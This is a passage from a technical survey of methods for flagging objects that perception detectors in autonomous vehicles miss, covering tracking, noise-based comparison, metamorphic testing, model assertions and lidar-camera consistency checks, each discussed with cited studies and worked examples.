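Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot flag an object the detector never detects. They also give the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway and is first detected ten frames later, when a collision may already have happened. A tracker that runs only forwards in time cannot flag those ten frames either.

This blind spot was large for older detectors. In *Tracking the Trackers* (2017), the person detector never found 18 percent of the people in labelled video, even at a permissive confidence threshold, and never found 55 percent at a stricter one. A person counted as found if at least one detection had an overlap above 50 percent. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) describes a similar problem with YOLO. Tracking raised recall only slightly, because the detector seldom found an animal in one frame and then missed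 it in several later ones. Tracking also lowered precision considerably by following false detections.

When a vehicle drives towards an object, the object looks small at first, so the detector tends to find it late. Tracking the object backwards from its first detection can locate it in the earlier frames where the detector missed it. *Label and Sample* (2018) labelled cars by playing the video in reverse, starting from hand-drawn boxes on nearby cars and tracking them into the distance.

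Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Once Detected, Never Lost*, extended tracks in both directions, using laser data from Waymo's driving dataset. Their tracker keeps a track alive through any gap by predicting the object's position from its motion, then runs the same prediction backwards from the first detection. The added boxes are often inaccurate, and many are false, so a second network examines the laser points along the entire track and corrects the position and confidence of every box. Fan and colleagues counted the labelled boxes that no prediction touched at all:

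| Tracks | Vehicle boxes missed entirely | Pedestrian boxes missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Not extended | 2.00% | 2.20% |
| Extended forwards | 0.87% | 0.82% |
| Extended both ways | 0.48% | 0.53% |

Backward tracking removed almost half of the vehicle misses that remained after forward tracking, and the number of confident false detections did not rise. The measure is lenient, since an object counts as found if even a low-confidence box overlaps it slightly. The second network also learned from human labels. Fan and colleagues built the system to label data automatically, but the boxes it adds to a detector's output could also serve as suspected misses.

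Half of the objects it still missed had fewer than 5 laser points on them, and 90 percent had fewer than 24. Misses were also concentrated in short tracks, usually under 2.5 seconds, which give the detector fewer chances to find the object even once.

An extended track can also pass through places where the object is hidden. *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (Liu and Caesar, 2023) uses lane maps to reconstruct the paths of hidden vehicles. These paths are useful for labelling, but a detector has not failed if it misses a car hidden behind a lorry. Fan and colleagues remove any box that contains no laser points, which also excludes most fully hidden objects.

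No amount of tracking from detections can find an object that the detector misses from beginning to end. The first evidence of the object has to come from elsewhere, and movement is one possibility. Harley, Potdar and colleagues (2021), in *Track, Check, Repeat*, find objects in unlabelled video because they move independently of the background:

1. Estimate how far each pixel moves between two frames. This is optical flow.
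2. Repeat the estimate from the second frame to the first, and discard pixels that do not return close to where they started.
3. Use depth measurements to work out the camera's own movement, and subtract it.
4. Keep connected regions whose remaining movement stands out from their surroundings.

The check in the second step compares the forward flow $f$ with the backward flow $b$ at the point where the pixel arrives, and accepts the pixel if

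$$\|f+b\|<0.01\,(\|f\|+\|b\|)+0.1$$

A pixel that moves 20 pixels to the right and 19.7 back has an error of 0.3, which passes because the limit is 0.01 × (20 + 19.7) + 0.1 = 0.497. About 80 percent of the camera movement estimates on KITTI passed a similar comparison.

Harley and colleagues then train new detectors on the moving regions. These detectors learn what the objects look like, so they can also find a car that is standing still. The researchers' aim was to learn to detect and track objects without labels, but one could also use their method to check an existing detector by comparing its boxes with the objects the method finds. Any object without a box would be a suspected miss. This method would still miss objects that never move and don't look like anything that does.

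Laser data can also suggest which objects a detector missed. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) removes the ground from the laser points, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each one. It merges these boxes with the detector's and tracks objects of unknown class separately. A cluster can come from a bush or a wall as easily as from a car, so a cluster without a detection is weak evidence of a miss until a further rule compares it with the camera image. Keeping only moving clusters would exclude most bushes and walls. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) predicts motion from laser points without classifying objects, and one version of the method needs no human annotations.

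*Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026) considers vehicles that receive a list of tracked objects from a roadside server. The vehicle finds false tracks by matching the list with its own detections. Missed objects are harder to check this way, so the vehicle instead tests whether its planned path would hit anything on a grid map of its surroundings. This test covers the misses that matter most for safety at that moment, but it does not detect a missed car beside the path.

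### When the tracker is wrong

A tracker can drift off a car and onto the hedge behind it. The detector then correctly returns no box at the tracklet's position, but the system flags a possible missed car. The random forest can remove some of these errors, but its features describe only boxes, confidence scores and track length, not the image inside the box. A box of plausible size in a plausible place, with nothing overlapping it, therefore has much the same features whether it contains a car or a hedge.

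It helps to limit how long a track can continue without a matching detection. *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) follows a lost object for at most one second, or ten frames, and checks whether another object mostly covers its expected position. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) drops a track that matches detections in only a few frames and then goes unmatched for more than five, since it probably began with a false detection. With such limits, long misses, which are among the most dangerous, get few flags or none.

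Tracking in both directions provides a different check. *ABOShips* (2021), a labelled dataset of ships, used a tracker to carry labels from frame to frame, both forwards and backwards. It split the track where the two passes conflicted, because either something had hidden the ship or the tracker had drifted onto another object. The same test could apply to a gap between two detections. If the tracker runs forwards from the detection before the gap and backwards from the one after it, the two paths should meet on the same object.

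In *Collecting Consistently High Quality Object Tracks with Minimal Human Involvement*, Anjum, Jain and Gurari (2024) compare the contents of the boxes. They train a network on object-like regions from unlabelled video to represent an object's appearance as a list of numbers. A person draws a box around an object in its first frame, and a tracker follows it. In each new frame, the network compares the tracked patch with the one the person marked. If their similarity falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the system looks up to 20 frames ahead, selects the frame with the lowest similarity and prompts the person to redraw the box.

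The tests used existing labels in place of a human annotator. With the tracker OSTrack on pedestrian videos, the share of boxes that overlapped the true box by more than 70 percent was 0.55 when the annotator drew only the first box. It rose to 0.79 with about five boxes per pedestrian in frames the system chose, compared with 0.71 when the same number of boxes came from evenly spaced frames. On two other datasets, the advantage over even spacing was only about 0.01, although it was larger for small, fast or heavily hidden objects. These figures measure the quality of the finished tracks, not how often the tracker had really failed when the system requested a box.

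In a search for missed objects, the same network could compare an unmatched tracklet with the last patch that the detector recognised. If the tracklet had drifted onto a hedge, it would no longer look similar, and the system could drop it. But a car also looks different after it turns or drives into shadow, which may be why the detector lost it. A strict similarity threshold would therefore remove real misses along with the tracker's mistakes.

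Point trackers, which follow individual points instead of boxes, can spread errors in the same way. *Motion Cues from Image-based Point Tracking for LiDAR Scene Flow Estimation* (2026) uses them to improve training labels for movement in lidar data, but warns that tracking failures can put wrong labels into the training set.

A more formal approach treats tracker failure as a statistical test. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, give each frame a quality score $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and accumulate evidence of failure whenever it falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$:

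$$X_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(\epsilon-M_i)\bigr)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and the system raises an alarm when it reaches 10. The weight $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier frames. With a tolerance of 0.55, a weight of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2, each frame multiplies the evidence by 1.315, so the system raises an alarm after nine frames. If the expected quality never drops below the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 10 percent, however long the video.

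False alarms stayed below 10 percent in the main experiments, but the quality score there came from the overlap with hand-labelled boxes. On unlabelled video, the test must use the tracker's own confidence, so the guarantee applies to low confidence rather than to loss of the object. Confidence can stay high after the tracker has moved to something else. In one video, the tracker drifted off a sheep while its peak score remained high, and the test based on that score never raised an alarm.

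## Running the same footage twice, with and without added noise

Running a detector twice on the same image, once as recorded and once with a slight blur or some added noise, can reveal weak detections. If the blur makes a pedestrian's box vanish, the original detection was fragile, even if it looked normal. This method needs only one image, whereas tracking needs several frames and the stereo method needs a second camera.

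### Small changes to labelled images

The idea grew out of tests on labelled images. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, ran several of the best person detectors of the time on images with blur, haze, defocus and other common kinds of damage. They measured the effect by the rate of false detections one must accept to still find the person. After the image changes, the person's box has a new confidence, and the threshold has to drop to that level to keep the box. This also lets in false detections elsewhere. For a confidence $s$, the rate is

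$$r(s)=\frac{\text{false detections with confidence of at least } s}{\text{number of images}}$$

Suppose a detector gives these results on 10,000 labelled images:

| Confidence threshold | False detections | Rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 20,000 | 2 |

If a blur lowers a person's confidence score from 0.95 to 0.60, the false detection rate needed to find them rises 50-fold. If it lowers the score to 0.20, the rate rises 2,000-fold, and at ten frames a second the detector would produce 20 false detections every second. The drop in confidence alone would be harder to interpret, because a score of 0.60 can mean different things in different detectors.

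*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* shows images where moderate blur or haze raised the false-positive rate needed for a detector called MS-CNN to detect a person by three to five orders of magnitude. These images had the largest changes in rate, so they don't indicate the typical effect, but the increase is very large by the standards of the field. An earlier benchmark from the same institute, described in the National Robotics Engineering Center's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, scores person detectors at false-positive rates between 0.001 and 0.1. If those are also rates per image, then after a thousandfold increase, a person who was detectable at any rate in that range would be detected only at a rate of at least one false detection per image. Pezzementi and colleagues also report catastrophic drops in performance after image changes that people can barely see.

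Some of their changes used depth. Real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, so a uniform grey layer over the whole image is a poor imitation. A standard formula for the brightness of a hazy pixel is

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta Z}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta Z})$$

where $J$ is the pixel's brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the haze, $Z$ the distance and $\beta$ the density. With a density of 0.01 per metre, a person 20 metres away keeps 82 percent of their contrast, and a person 100 metres away only 37 percent. Defocus also depends on distance. Pezzementi and colleagues used pairs of stereo images to make both effects more realistic. In some cases they could predict how well a detector would cope with the realistic versions without any depth information, which is useful for footage from a single camera.

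### Hologram and the missing labels

Two of the paper's authors, Michael Wagner and Philip Koopman, also ran Edge Case Research, a company that tests autonomous systems. Its product Hologram applied the same idea to unlabelled video. Ansys Advantage's *Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020), an article in the magazine of the software company that sold Hologram as part of SCADE Vision, describes the procedure:

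1. Run the detector on the original video and store its detections.
2. Blur or sharpen the video slightly, so that a person would still recognise every object.
3. Run the detector on the altered video.
4. Compare the two sets of detections frame by frame and ignore small differences.
5. Mark weak detections in orange and missed objects in red, so that an analyst can review them.

The detector's output on the original clip replaces manual labels. The software also shows each object's earlier and later frames. A box that flickers orange before turning green, for example, indicates that detection was unreliable when the object first came into view. Analysts can then tag suspected causes, such as glare, low contrast or leaves behind a stop sign, and check whether the same conditions appear in other flagged scenes.

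Without labels, however, a difference between the runs is ambiguous:

| Original clip | Altered clip | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Strong box | A real object that the detector finds reliably, or a persistent false detection |
| Box | Weak box or none | A real object that the detector barely finds, or a false detection that the change weakened |
| No box | Box | A missed object that became easier to find, or a new false detection |
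| No box | No box | Empty background, or an object that the detector misses both times |

Without labels, a company also can't calculate the false-detection rate directly. It could estimate the rate by looking up the confidence scores in a table from a labelled test set, but the table may not be valid for footage from a different place or camera.

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, presents Hologram and then several failures that seem to depend on an object's surroundings. A detector missed a person next to a light pole, and another miss occurred in front of a dark vehicle. In a third case, it put a box on a lane marking but missed a real cyclist. The slides don't compare the same person with and without the pole, so they can't establish that the pole caused the first miss, though a pole might obscure the outline of a person beside it.

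In another example, from Ansys Advantage, a detector repeatedly found pedestrians along a street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest. According to the article, this happened because the training data contained no such vests. The problem is common enough that Koopman (2026) still lists people dressed in yellow as an edge case, his term for anything the training covered insufficiently. Such a miss is also hard to detect by comparing two runs, because the comparison can help only if the detector finds the worker in at least one version of some frame, perhaps when they are closer or when sharpening makes their outline clearer.

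The patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception System Quality* (2022), first filed in 2018, describes a comparison of this kind in which the software may alter one or both video streams. Another application, *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems*, whose inventors include Doonan, Myers and Koopman, adds relabelling and retraining. Its claims include repeating the process until new labels no longer help, then redesigning the detector. In February 2026, a US examiner rejected all the claims under review in a non-final decision. He considered it obvious to compare results on original and noisy data, given two earlier patent applications. Prosecution Insights (2026) reproduces the decision under the application's title.

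If the comparison itself is simple, much of Hologram's value must lie in how it selects the differences a person should review. That selection method is proprietary, and MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, a repost of an EE Times article, reports that Koopman called it the company's "secret sauces". Ansys Advantage claims that the software finds detection problems 30 times faster than manual analysis, but does not give the share of flags that were real failures. Edge Case Research does not appear to have published a precision figure elsewhere.

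### From a fragile detection to a real miss

When a box disappears only in the altered clip, the detector has not missed anything in the original footage. The flag is a prediction that it will miss similar objects in other, unaltered footage. This is weaker evidence than an unmatched tracklet, which points to a particular object that the detector may have missed in a particular frame.

The prediction holds only if real footage contains changes that affect the detector in much the same way as the artificial ones, and if a fragile detection in one frame indicates a weakness that recurs in similar scenes.

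There is good evidence that small natural changes can make detectors fail. For example, Shankar and colleagues found that mAP dropped between nearly identical video frames. But they did not test whether detectors lose the same objects under artificial noise as they do in neighbouring frames.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared the effects of artificial damage and real bad weather on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The models had trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of city driving in good conditions. Their average scores under artificial damage of medium severity had a very strong positive correlation with their scores on ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Scores under the most harmful type of damage had an even stronger correlation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents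 the same analysis, again for segmentation models, although it also benchmarks detectors. It concludes that researchers don't need to collect images in bad weather, because artificial damage is a reliable substitute.

That conclusion is too strong if the goal is to find individual failures. The correlation shows that models which do well under artificial damage also tend to do well in bad weather, but this could simply be because better models do better on everything. A model could miss as many pedestrians in artificial fog as in real fog, but miss different ones. Medium damage is also considerably stronger than the slight changes that Hologram uses.

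A retraining experiment offers somewhat more direct support. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) studied a segmentation model and a system that steers and controls speed. Retraining with common artificial image changes improved performance in new weather conditions, so they probably expose some of the same weaknesses as the weather. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, still call field data the gold standard. They work at Kitware, which develops a toolkit for artificial image changes, and recommend using such changes alongside field data to find where a model is most fragile.

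The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on labelled video. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 pedestrians in a set of frames, and adding slight noise makes it miss 100 of them. Researchers could then check how often it misses each of the 1,000 in the next ten unaltered frames. If it misses 30 of those 100 at least once (30 percent) but only 45 of the other 900 (5 percent), the noise test provides useful information about real failures. The comparison should be between pedestrians with similar confidence scores in the original frames. Otherwise the noise test might only be finding low-confidence detections, which can be done with less computation by reading the scores.

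Low-confidence detections seriously complicate the comparison. With a threshold of 0.50, a change that lowers every score by 0.03 removes the detection of a distant pedestrian at 0.52 but keeps one at 0.54, even though the two are almost equally fragile. A fall from 0.95 to 0.20 is much more revealing, because the original score was too high to suggest a problem. Averaging such differences over many images can produce a stability score for a detector, but finding failures requires looking at individual cases.

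### Metamorphic testing

Running the same footage with and without added noise is an example of metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering. The tester changes a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The expected connection between inputs and outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, shifting the image 20 pixels to the right should move every box by the same amount, while adding slight noise should leave the boxes where they are. As *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) explains, the tester can check whether a relation holds without knowing the correct output for either input.

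*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image $I$. Adding an independent region $R$ to the image should not remove any lesion it has already found:

$$\text{detect}(I)\subseteq \text{detect}(I+R)$$

It also suggests that object recognition should find the same objects whether a video plays forwards or backwards. Checking this can reveal errors in systems that combine several frames, but not in a detector that processes each frame separately, because reversing the video doesn't change the individual frames.

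Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, applied the technique to detectors by adding an object to a photograph. Their system, MetaOD, cuts objects out of other photographs, selects ones that suit the scene and pastes one where it does not overlap any existing object. It adjusts the new object to the average size of others of its class. The detector then runs on both images, and MetaOD ignores its result for the added object $o$. For a background image $i$ and an altered image $i'$, the remaining boxes must satisfy

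$$\text{mAP}\bigl(d(i),\,d(i')-o\bigr)=100\%$$

MetaOD computes mAP by treating the detections $d(i)$ on the original image as the true boxes. Boxes can move a little without lowering mAP, as long as they still overlap enough. If the detector finds four cars in the original but only three of them after the insertion, mAP falls below 100 percent and MetaOD reports an error.

Wang and Su tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public models. MetaOD reported 38,345 errors from 292,206 images, or about 13 percent. In one traffic scene, adding a vehicle made a detector miss a cyclist and several cars. When Wang and Su inspected the errors, they found only missed objects and false detections, with no wrong classes or badly placed boxes. Retraining one model on images that had caused errors raised its mAP only slightly, from a very low 9.3 to 10.5.

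MetaOD tests the influence of surroundings more directly than Koopman's examples, because the cyclist's pixels stay the same. However, Wang and Su acknowledge that an unnaturally blended object can affect a detector. They therefore exclude the added object from the comparison, but its artificial edges might still influence nearby detections.

If the change should have had no effect, a violated relation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. For example, if the detector mistakes a hedge for a car in the original image and correctly ignores it after the insertion, MetaOD still reports an error, even though the altered image has the better answer. An error that occurs only in the altered image can be even less useful to find, because that image may be one that no camera would ever record.

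### Choosing what to change

Almost any change to the images will reveal failures if it is strong enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues catalogued 38 types of image change from earlier research and removed those that could make the test invalid, such as rotations that turned the road upside down and style transfers that produced unrealistic textures. They tested 32, including noise, blur, weather effects and changes of colour, and all 32 exposed failures in the driving systems. To set the strength of each change, they increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five steps. A failure at the top step is therefore much weaker evidence of a weakness in ordinary conditions than a failure at the first.

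Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, pointed out that researchers had not systematically defined what counts as a small change. They proposed setting the limits through studies of human perception and demonstrated this on an object detector. These limits are a reasonable standard for what a detector should tolerate, but they do not measure how often changes of that size occur on the road.

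Real footage can also combine several changes, such as darkness, motion blur and sensor noise. *TestifAI* (2026) tests classifiers on such combinations, using labelled images. Three changes at six strengths each give 216 combinations. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for combinations that make a model change its answer about underwater waste, and compares the algorithm with random search. The order of the changes can matter, because noise added before blurring gets blurred too, while noise added afterwards stays sharp.

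Like Hologram, *SETA* (2026) stores the output on the unaltered image as a reference before damaging the image. It tests a railway system that contains a small YOLO detector and five classifiers. Separate relations for each type of model help identify which component caused a failure.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) searches for the smallest local change that makes an object detector fail. It also examines weaker changes, which may still violate a metamorphic relation without causing an outright failure. This search can find weaknesses that random noise misses, but the smallest harmful change may be a pattern that never occurs in real footage. As a useful check, the experiments also apply changes found with one detector to another. A change that defeats both is less likely to exploit a quirk of one network.

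## Hand-written consistency rules for video and several sensors

A metamorphic relation limits how a detector's output may change when the image changes. Developers can also write rules about the output itself, for example that a car should not vanish for a tenth of a second. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls such rules model assertions, after the assertions programmers put in software to catch impossible values.

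A model assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. The score can be a yes or no, or a number such as how many objects flicker in a frame. A score of zero is an abstention and doesn't mean the output is correct. The scores don't need calibration, because the methods that use them use only their order.

### Rules for a single camera

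Kang and colleagues wrote three rules for vehicles in a night-time street video. "Flicker" flags a vehicle that disappears and soon returns, and "appear" flags one that shows up and soon disappears. "Multibox" flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, which often means the detector has put several boxes on one car.

Flicker and appear work in much the same way:

1. Run the detector on every frame. Give each new box an identity, and let it keep that identity as long as it persists.
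2. For each identity, note the frames in which it is present.
3. Count how often it switches between present and absent within a window of *T* seconds.
4. Allow one switch, because vehicles enter and leave the view. Flag two or more.

Suppose the window is one second and the video runs at 30 frames per second. The detector finds a car up to frame 140, misses it in frames 141 to 143 and finds it again in frame 144. The detection switches twice in a tenth of a second, so the flicker rule flags the car. The rule covers longer gaps than Jin and colleagues' search for single-frame gaps, but it also flags a car that passes behind a tree for half a second.

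The same code can check other attributes, such as whether an object keeps its class. None of the rules took more than 60 lines, even counting shared functions such as the one that computes overlap.

### How often the rules were right

To measure precision, Kang and colleagues drew 50 random flags for each rule and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong. They ran SSD, a 2016 detector trained on still photographs, on the camera images. The table also includes a rule that compares camera and lidar detections on nuScenes, a labelled driving dataset.

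| Rule | Flags with a model error | Flags with a model or identity error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 96% | 100% |
| Appear | 88% | 100% |
| Multibox | 100% | not applicable |
| Lidar–camera agreement | 98% | not applicable |

In two of the 50 flicker flags and six of the 50 appear flags, the detector was right and the software had linked the boxes incorrectly. Two other rules, for television news and heart recordings, had a precision of 100 percent, so the overall range is 88 to 100 percent. With samples this small, a measured precision of 88 percent is compatible with a true precision between about 76 and 94 percent.

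The flags could well have lower precision with a better detector. It would make fewer mistakes, but just as many cars would pass behind trees, so a larger share of the flags would come from real events rather than detector mistakes.

The rules also caught errors that the detector made with high confidence. Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each of the three video rules found, and some had higher confidence than 94 percent of all boxes in the video. A vehicle that flickers out has no box and so no confidence score, so for flicker they used the average confidence of the surrounding boxes. Uncertainty sampling, the usual way to look for errors, selects the outputs the model is least confident about, so it would miss these high-confidence errors.

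Kang and colleagues measured what share of errors a rule caught in human labels, but not in the detector's output. A commercial labelling service drew 469 boxes on 1,000 frames of the street video and gave 32 of them the wrong class. A rule that tracked objects and compared their classes across frames caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5 percent. Labelling errors may differ from detector errors, but the result shows that a sensible rule can miss most errors. If a labeller mistakes a van for a car in every frame, the labels are consistent and the rule does not flag them.

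*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) applied a similar overlap rule to recordings of automatic emergency braking. The rule flagged 38 events in which the recorded boxes of road users overlapped, which suggests a perception error because two solid objects can't occupy the same space. Three human annotators were told to report such overlaps, but they individually found between 50 and 97 percent of the 38 events, and all three missed one of them. In three cases, at least one annotator also reported an overlap when the road users had only come close. For a condition this easy to define, a rule can be more reliable than a person. The study still calls for additional monitors, because overlapping boxes are only one kind of perception error.

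### Comparing lidar with the camera

Kang and colleagues' contacts at a driverless car company had noticed that detectors for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, sometimes disagreed with detectors for camera images. A lidar detector returns three-dimensional boxes, so the rule has to project them into the image before it can compare them:

1. Convert the corners of each lidar box into the camera's coordinates, using the known positions of the two sensors.
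2. Project each corner into the image. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead lands $fX/Z$ pixels from the image centre, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels.
3. Draw the smallest rectangle around the projected corners.
4. Count the rectangles that overlap no camera box, and return the count as the severity score.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead projects to a rectangle 90 pixels wide in the image. If the camera detector has no box there, the score rises by one.

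The example function in the paper counts only lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps, so a car that only the camera detector finds adds nothing to the score. It also treats any overlap as a match. If the camera detector misses a car partly behind another, the front car's camera box may overlap the rear car's lidar box and hide the miss.

Kang and colleagues write that when the rule triggers, at least one sensor's output must be wrong, but this is true only if the sensors are properly aligned. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that a bumpy road can shift the lidar's mounting position. If the lidar turns by one degree, the projected boxes move by about 17 pixels in the example above. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away spans only 10 pixels, so the two boxes no longer touch, even though both detectors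 have found the pedestrian.

### Which sensor missed the object

The lidar–camera rule doesn't show which detector made the mistake. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the camera detector missed a car on the right, and the lidar detector overestimated the size of a truck on the left.

The type of object gives some indication of which detector missed it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on nuScenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each had found. For objects that only one detector found, the last column below gives the share missed by the camera detector, calculated from their figures.

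| Object | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera missed it, of one-sided detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 72% |
| Truck | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 89% |
| Car | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 79% |
| Pedestrian | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 60% |
| Bicycle | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 57% |
| Traffic cone | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 46% |

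If only the lidar detector finds a truck, the camera detector probably missed it. But these figures cover only real objects. On unlabelled video, the lidar box could also be a false detection, which Cao and colleagues did not study.

Comparing these two detectors cannot reveal the objects in the "neither" column, which both detectors missed. The camera detector missed 53.6 percent of all objects, and the lidar detector found only some of these, amounting to 22.4 percent of all objects. Even a perfect comparison would therefore reveal only 42 percent of the camera detector's misses and 22 percent of the lidar detector's. The share of objects that both detectors missed rises from 5.2 percent within 10 metres to 58.3 percent beyond 50 metres.

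These limits are probably somewhat pessimistic for a rule that compares boxes in the image. Cao and colleagues matched boxes as seen from above, so a camera detector that found a car but misjudged its distance by a few metres could count as missing it. The limits also depend on the detectors. When they used stronger detectors, the share of objects that both found rose and the share that neither found fell.

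Ramanagopal and colleagues' stereo cue uses a second camera beside the first, which captures almost the same image and feeds the same detector, so the two views are likely to share failures. Adding lidar should make the causes of failure more varied, yet nearly a third of the objects were still missed by both detectors.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes detecting a fault from identifying its source, and combines the results of many checks in a diagnostic graph. For instance, if the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar while those two agree, the camera is the likely source of the fault.

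*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) combines several models in environments that differ from their training data. It learns rules about when each model tends to be wrong, then tries to keep as many predictions as possible while limiting contradictions between them. This method outperformed the individual models on numerous test datasets. In a follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), the only hand-written rule is that an object can't belong to two classes. That keeps the method independent of any particular scene, but the rule doesn't cover cases where one model finds a pedestrian and another finds nothing, because no classes conflict.

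### Choosing which flagged frames to label

Rules can easily flag more frames than anyone can afford to label. Kang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their algorithm, BAL, works in rounds:

1. In the first round, choose flagged frames at random from all the rules. Label them and retrain the detector.
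2. Run the rules again and calculate by what percentage the number of flags from each rule has fallen.
3. Choose a rule at random, with a probability proportional to that fall, then choose one of its frames, with a preference for higher severity. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Reserve a quarter of the budget for frames drawn evenly from all the rules, so that none is neglected.
5. If no rule's flags fell by at least 1 percent, use random or uncertainty sampling instead.

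Suppose retraining reduces flicker flags by 20 percent, from 2,000 to 1,600, and appear flags by 10 percent, from 500 to 450, but leaves multibox flags at 300. Of the next 100 frames, 25 come evenly from the three rules. The other 75 are split in proportion to the percentage reductions, so on average 50 come from flicker and 25 from appear.

On the street video, Kang and colleagues labelled 100 frames per round for five rounds and tested the detector on a different day. BAL reached an mAP of 62 with 40 percent fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling. It was 1.5 points ahead of both after the fifth round, and it also beat both on nuScenes. On heart recordings, where they had only one rule, choosing flagged examples generally matched or beat the two baselines.

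Much of the 40 percent saving may come from using flagged frames at all, rather than from the bandit. By the last round, BAL was ahead of a simpler baseline that drew frames evenly from everything the rules had flagged, but the paper gives no label saving for that comparison, so the bandit's share of the saving is unknown. The street video results also come from only two runs.

BAL assumes that fewer flags mean a more accurate detector. This is reasonable when the new training data have correct labels, but it isn't true in general, since a detector that never returned a box would break none of the three video rules.

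Another assumption is that frames with higher severity are more useful to label. Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp (2025), in *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection*, found evidence against this with a different rule. They ran a lidar detector on KITTI driving data and on a mirror image of the same data, then compared the number of boxes:

$$S=\frac{|N_o-N_a|}{\max(N_o,N_a)}$$

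Here $N_o$ is the number of boxes in the original image and $N_a$ is the number in the mirror image. Two boxes against four give a score of 0.5, and 20 against 22 give 0.09. When Rivera and colleagues labelled the highest-scoring frames first, the detector did worse than with random selection at 20 to 40 percent of the data labelled, although they had expected these frames to be the most useful. When they started with the lowest scores above zero, the detector matched the mAP of random selection with half as many labelled frames.

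The formula may explain this. A score between 0 and 0.1 is possible only in a frame with more than ten boxes, so starting from the bottom favours crowded scenes, which contain more objects to learn from. Without the division by the number of boxes, the advantage disappeared. If this explanation is correct, labelling half as many frames takes more than half the work, because each frame has more boxes to draw. The advantage over random selection was only 1 to 2 points of mAP, and the plotted results are the best of three runs.

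### Corrected boxes as training labels

The software can use some rules to propose corrections as well as flag likely errors. If a car's detection briefly disappears, the software can add a box at the average of the car's positions in the surrounding frames. If an object's predicted class changes, the software can assign the class predicted most often for that object. Kang and colleagues used such corrections as weak labels, which are program-generated training labels that may be wrong.

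For the street video, retraining SSD on 750 frames that had triggered the flicker rule and 250 random frames raised its mAP from 34.4 to 49.9. The reported relative gain is 46 percent, although the two scores give 45. On nuScenes, mAP rose from 10.6 to 14.1, a gain of 33 percent.

The baseline in both cases was SSD trained on COCO photographs, before any retraining, so some of the improvement may come from exposure to the new camera and scene. Retraining SSD on the same 1,000 frames with its own uncorrected boxes would have been a useful control. Ošep and colleagues found that retraining a detector on its own confident boxes hardly helped, which suggests that the corrections did contribute, but that study used a different detector and different video.

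On nuScenes, the weak labels for the camera came from the lidar detector's boxes, so the method treated the lidar detector as correct whenever the two detectors disagreed. That is reasonable for cars, judging by Cao and colleagues' figures for newer detectors, but it turns every false lidar detection into a training label. The camera detector needed no new human labels, but the lidar detector had been trained on 350 labelled scenes.

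### Rules learned from existing labels

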